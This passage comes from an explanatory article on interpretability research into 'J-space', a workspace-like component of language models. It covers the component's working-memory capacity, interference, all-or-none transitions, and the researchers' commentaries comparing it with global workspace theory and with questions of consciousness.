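It is less clear whether other models work this way. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. Their tests on multilingual prompts and on recognising misspelled words succeeded, but those on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better. The researchers suspect that their factual questions were too easy, and that the other failures came from mistakes in the experiments or from Qwen being a weaker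 model.

### How much it holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated the capacity of J-space in two ways. First, they rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors and counted how many they could add before another one helped no more than a random vector would. The median was about 25. This is a poor count of ideas because several vectors can represent the same idea. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, point out in their commentary that a model's vocabulary may contain "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" as separate tokens. The vocabulary may also lack a token for "sheepdog", so the count can be too low as well as too high.

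The second estimate used lists of 80 words. At each comma, the researchers counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 J-lens readings in any of the workspace layers. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at a time. This number stayed flat as the list grew, with older words dropping out.

| What the researchers counted | Typical number |
|---|---|
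| J-lens vectors active at one position in one layer | 25 |
| Unrelated list words present in any workspace layer | 6 |
| Unrelated list words present in a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| Items in human working memory, for comparison | 3 or 4 |

With lists of related words, by contrast, the readings included words the model had not yet read. After "shark" alone, they included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After a few words of a list from one category, they included nearly all 80 words. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category rather than remembering dozens of separate words. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the contents of J-space at any moment may be best understood as a single "state of mind".

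The figure of six is close to human capacity, but it estimates how many unrelated words are active at once, not how many the model could repeat. After a word drops out of J-space, the model can still copy it from its position in the list. A person who loses a word from working memory can use it again only if they can recall it from longer-term memory.

### Interference

New content displaces old content. When eight animals were followed by colours, a single colour removed most of the animals from the top readings. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category disappeared within a few words of the next one starting. Words within a block stayed active long after the model had read them, so the change of topic seems to matter more than the passing of time.

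Psychologists often test for interference by giving people two tasks at once. Gurnee and colleagues similarly asked a model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, the two concepts hardly interfered with each other. At positions where one concept was among the top ten readings, the other was also among them 46% of the time. The figure was 53% in a control that measured the second concept in a separate prompt.

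When the model instead had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the fruits and the answer appeared together at only 9% of such positions, compared with 29% in the control. Mostly, the fruits were active at one token and the answer at another. The answer reached the top five readings somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only extra task, but in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept.

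Dehaene and Naccache describe this as a moderate loss of performance. But the model never had to give the answer, so the figures measure how often the answer appeared in the J-lens, not how often the model calculated correctly. Rankings can also exaggerate competition. If a calculation fills the top ten places with number words, "orange" will drop out of the top ten even if its activation hasn't changed. Measuring each concept's activation directly would avoid this problem.

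### All-or-none entry

Global workspace theory also predicts ignition, which isn't part of the usual definition of working memory. Ignition is a sudden, widespread burst of brain activity set off by a stimulus that reaches awareness. A slightly weaker stimulus fades away, and at the threshold the same stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes fades.

To look for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors *e* for two countries, A and B:

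(1 − α)*e*_B + α*e*_A

They raised α from 0 to 1 and measured how close each layer's activation was to the activation for each country alone. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from B to A as α rose. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation and then switched abruptly to the other's.

Even when the blend was balanced on average, the activations for individual prompts usually settled on one of the countries in the later layers. About halfway through the network, the J-space component had clearly split into two groups, while many of the remainders were still in between. A little later, the remainders had split too. J-space therefore settles somewhat sooner and more sharply than the rest of the activation.

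Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an all-or-none transition, but they don't think it fully demonstrates ignition. The experiment tests how a model chooses between two strong interpretations, whereas ignition also concerns whether a faint stimulus registers at all. They suggest showing a model images at different levels of contrast. As contrast increases, J-space should switch on abruptly at some level, while activity in earlier layers should rise steadily. Entry into the workspace should also depend on whether other content already occupies it, which the experiment with countries didn't test.

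### Control over what enters

A question can bring information into J-space. For example, "adjective" appeared there when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech. Direct instructions have weaker effects, and telling a model *not* to think about something does little to keep it out. People have the same difficulty, which psychologists call the white bear effect.

Gurnee and colleagues also found signs that a model registers such failures. They told it not to think about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" appeared among the top readings in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. These words did not appear in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

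Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the way people monitor their own errors. The Anthropic researchers are more cautious, because the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Comparing trials in which the concept entered J-space with trials in which it stayed out would be a useful check, but with these prompts the concept nearly always entered.

### A single or a double dissociation

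In the Spanish-passage experiment, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in J-space changed the language the model named but not the language in which it continued the passage. This is a single dissociation. To show a double dissociation, researchers would also need to disturb something outside J-space so that the model stopped continuing in Spanish but still named the language correctly.

General damage would be unlikely to make the model name Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, so greater fragility doesn't convincingly explain the wrong answers. But the model may still have been able to continue the passage only because the swap left the Spanish words in it intact.

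As with the imagined Python code, telling a model to imagine a sentence in the past tense affected J-space but hardly changed a tense probe that excluded J-space. A sentence that really was in the past tense did the opposite, raising the probe's reading by six standard deviations but leaving "past" far down the J-lens ranking. One measure is therefore unlikely to be simply more sensitive than the other. However, this dissociation is between two measurements and doesn't show which information the model uses.

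The experiment on naming or avoiding "France" comes closer to a double dissociation, since ablating the concept in the earlier workspace layers harmed only avoidance, while ablating it in the later ones harmed only naming. But both ablations removed J-lens vectors, so the experiment separates two stages of J-space, not J-space from the rest of the network. The later-layer result is unsurprising, because anything that makes a model less likely to say "France" will harm naming and not avoidance. The earlier-layer result is more informative, because removing a word's vector would normally make the model less likely to say that word, but here it made the model more likely to say it.

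### Differences from the brain

Dehaene and Naccache accept most of the parallels with their theory. A model can report the contents of J-space, many parts of the network can use them, and deliberate reasoning depends on them more than routine processing does. They find it especially interesting that this arrangement emerged in training without anyone designing it. They developed their commentary in discussions with Lindsey, and Anthropic added some experiments, including the one on avoiding "France", after the two commentators suggested similar tests.

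They consider the lack of recurrence a key difference between transformers and the brain. Loops between brain areas can keep a thought active and develop it for as long as necessary. In a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. An attention head can copy a result to a later position, but only in a later layer than the one that produced it, so the model eventually runs out of layers. To continue, it has to output tokens and read them back as input.

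The lack of loops matters less over short periods. Gurnee and colleagues note that a network without loops can imitate one with loops for as many steps as it has layers. Dehaene and Naccache agree that depth may partly replace time, and that generating text creates a loop. But a model lacks the spontaneous activity that a brain has when it receives no input.

J-space also has no neurons of its own, whereas global workspace theory predicts that the brain has specialised workspace neurons with long connections, especially common in the prefrontal cortex. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that physical constraints led brains to evolve dedicated cells, and regard the difference as largely irrelevant to what machines can do. The lack of dedicated neurons doesn't prevent J-space from being a functional component, since researchers can identify it with a fixed procedure.

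The local–global test would be particularly useful among the further tests they propose. A person hears sequences such as AAAAB. Someone who follows only the transitions between sounds expects another A at the end, while someone who has noticed that every sequence ends in B expects the B. In humans, the first kind of prediction continues during sleep and even coma, but the second depends on consciousness. If J-space plays a similar role, ablating it should impair only the second kind of prediction. They also suggest testing whether J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

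### One workspace or many separate contents

Butlin and colleagues question whether the contents of J-space belong together. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the network.
3. The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts its contents to all of them, as global workspace theory requires.

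They think the evidence strongly supports the first claim but only suggests the second. The representations used for arithmetic and for creative writing might become available through separate mechanisms and have little effect on each other. The J-lens could still detect both, because it picks up anything that makes the model more likely to say a word. This might also explain why J-lens vectors have unusually wide effects. The attention heads that copy J-space content are some evidence of a shared mechanism, but the researchers scored the heads by averages, so each might copy only some of the content well.

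On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the rest of the network consists of separate modules. They also say they don't know whether the competition they observed is as sharp as in the brain.

The distinction between the first two claims also matters for working memory, because a limit of six items is stronger evidence for it if all the items compete for the same space. Colours displaced animals, and fruit conflicted with arithmetic. Both results suggest that the items do compete, but researchers still don't know how anything enters J-space.

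### Working memory and experience

Whether a model has a working memory is a question about what its parts do, separate from whether the model experiences anything. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block similarly distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like.

The commentators disagree about how a global workspace relates to consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something consists entirely in its entering a global workspace, so for them the findings bear directly on whether Claude is conscious, but they stress that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has found so far, but remain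 highly uncertain about experience. Experience might require a living body, for example, or some other condition that theories based on humans leave out because all humans meet it. Nanda says the paper hardly changed his view.

Ablating part of J-space seems to affect how a model writes about anyone's experience, which is not evidence that the model has experiences of its own. When Gurnee and colleagues asked models to describe their stream of consciousness, the ablation made the descriptions much more mechanical, while other changes of the same size had little effect. The same thing happened when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years, and the ablation also reduced the language of experience in short stories.
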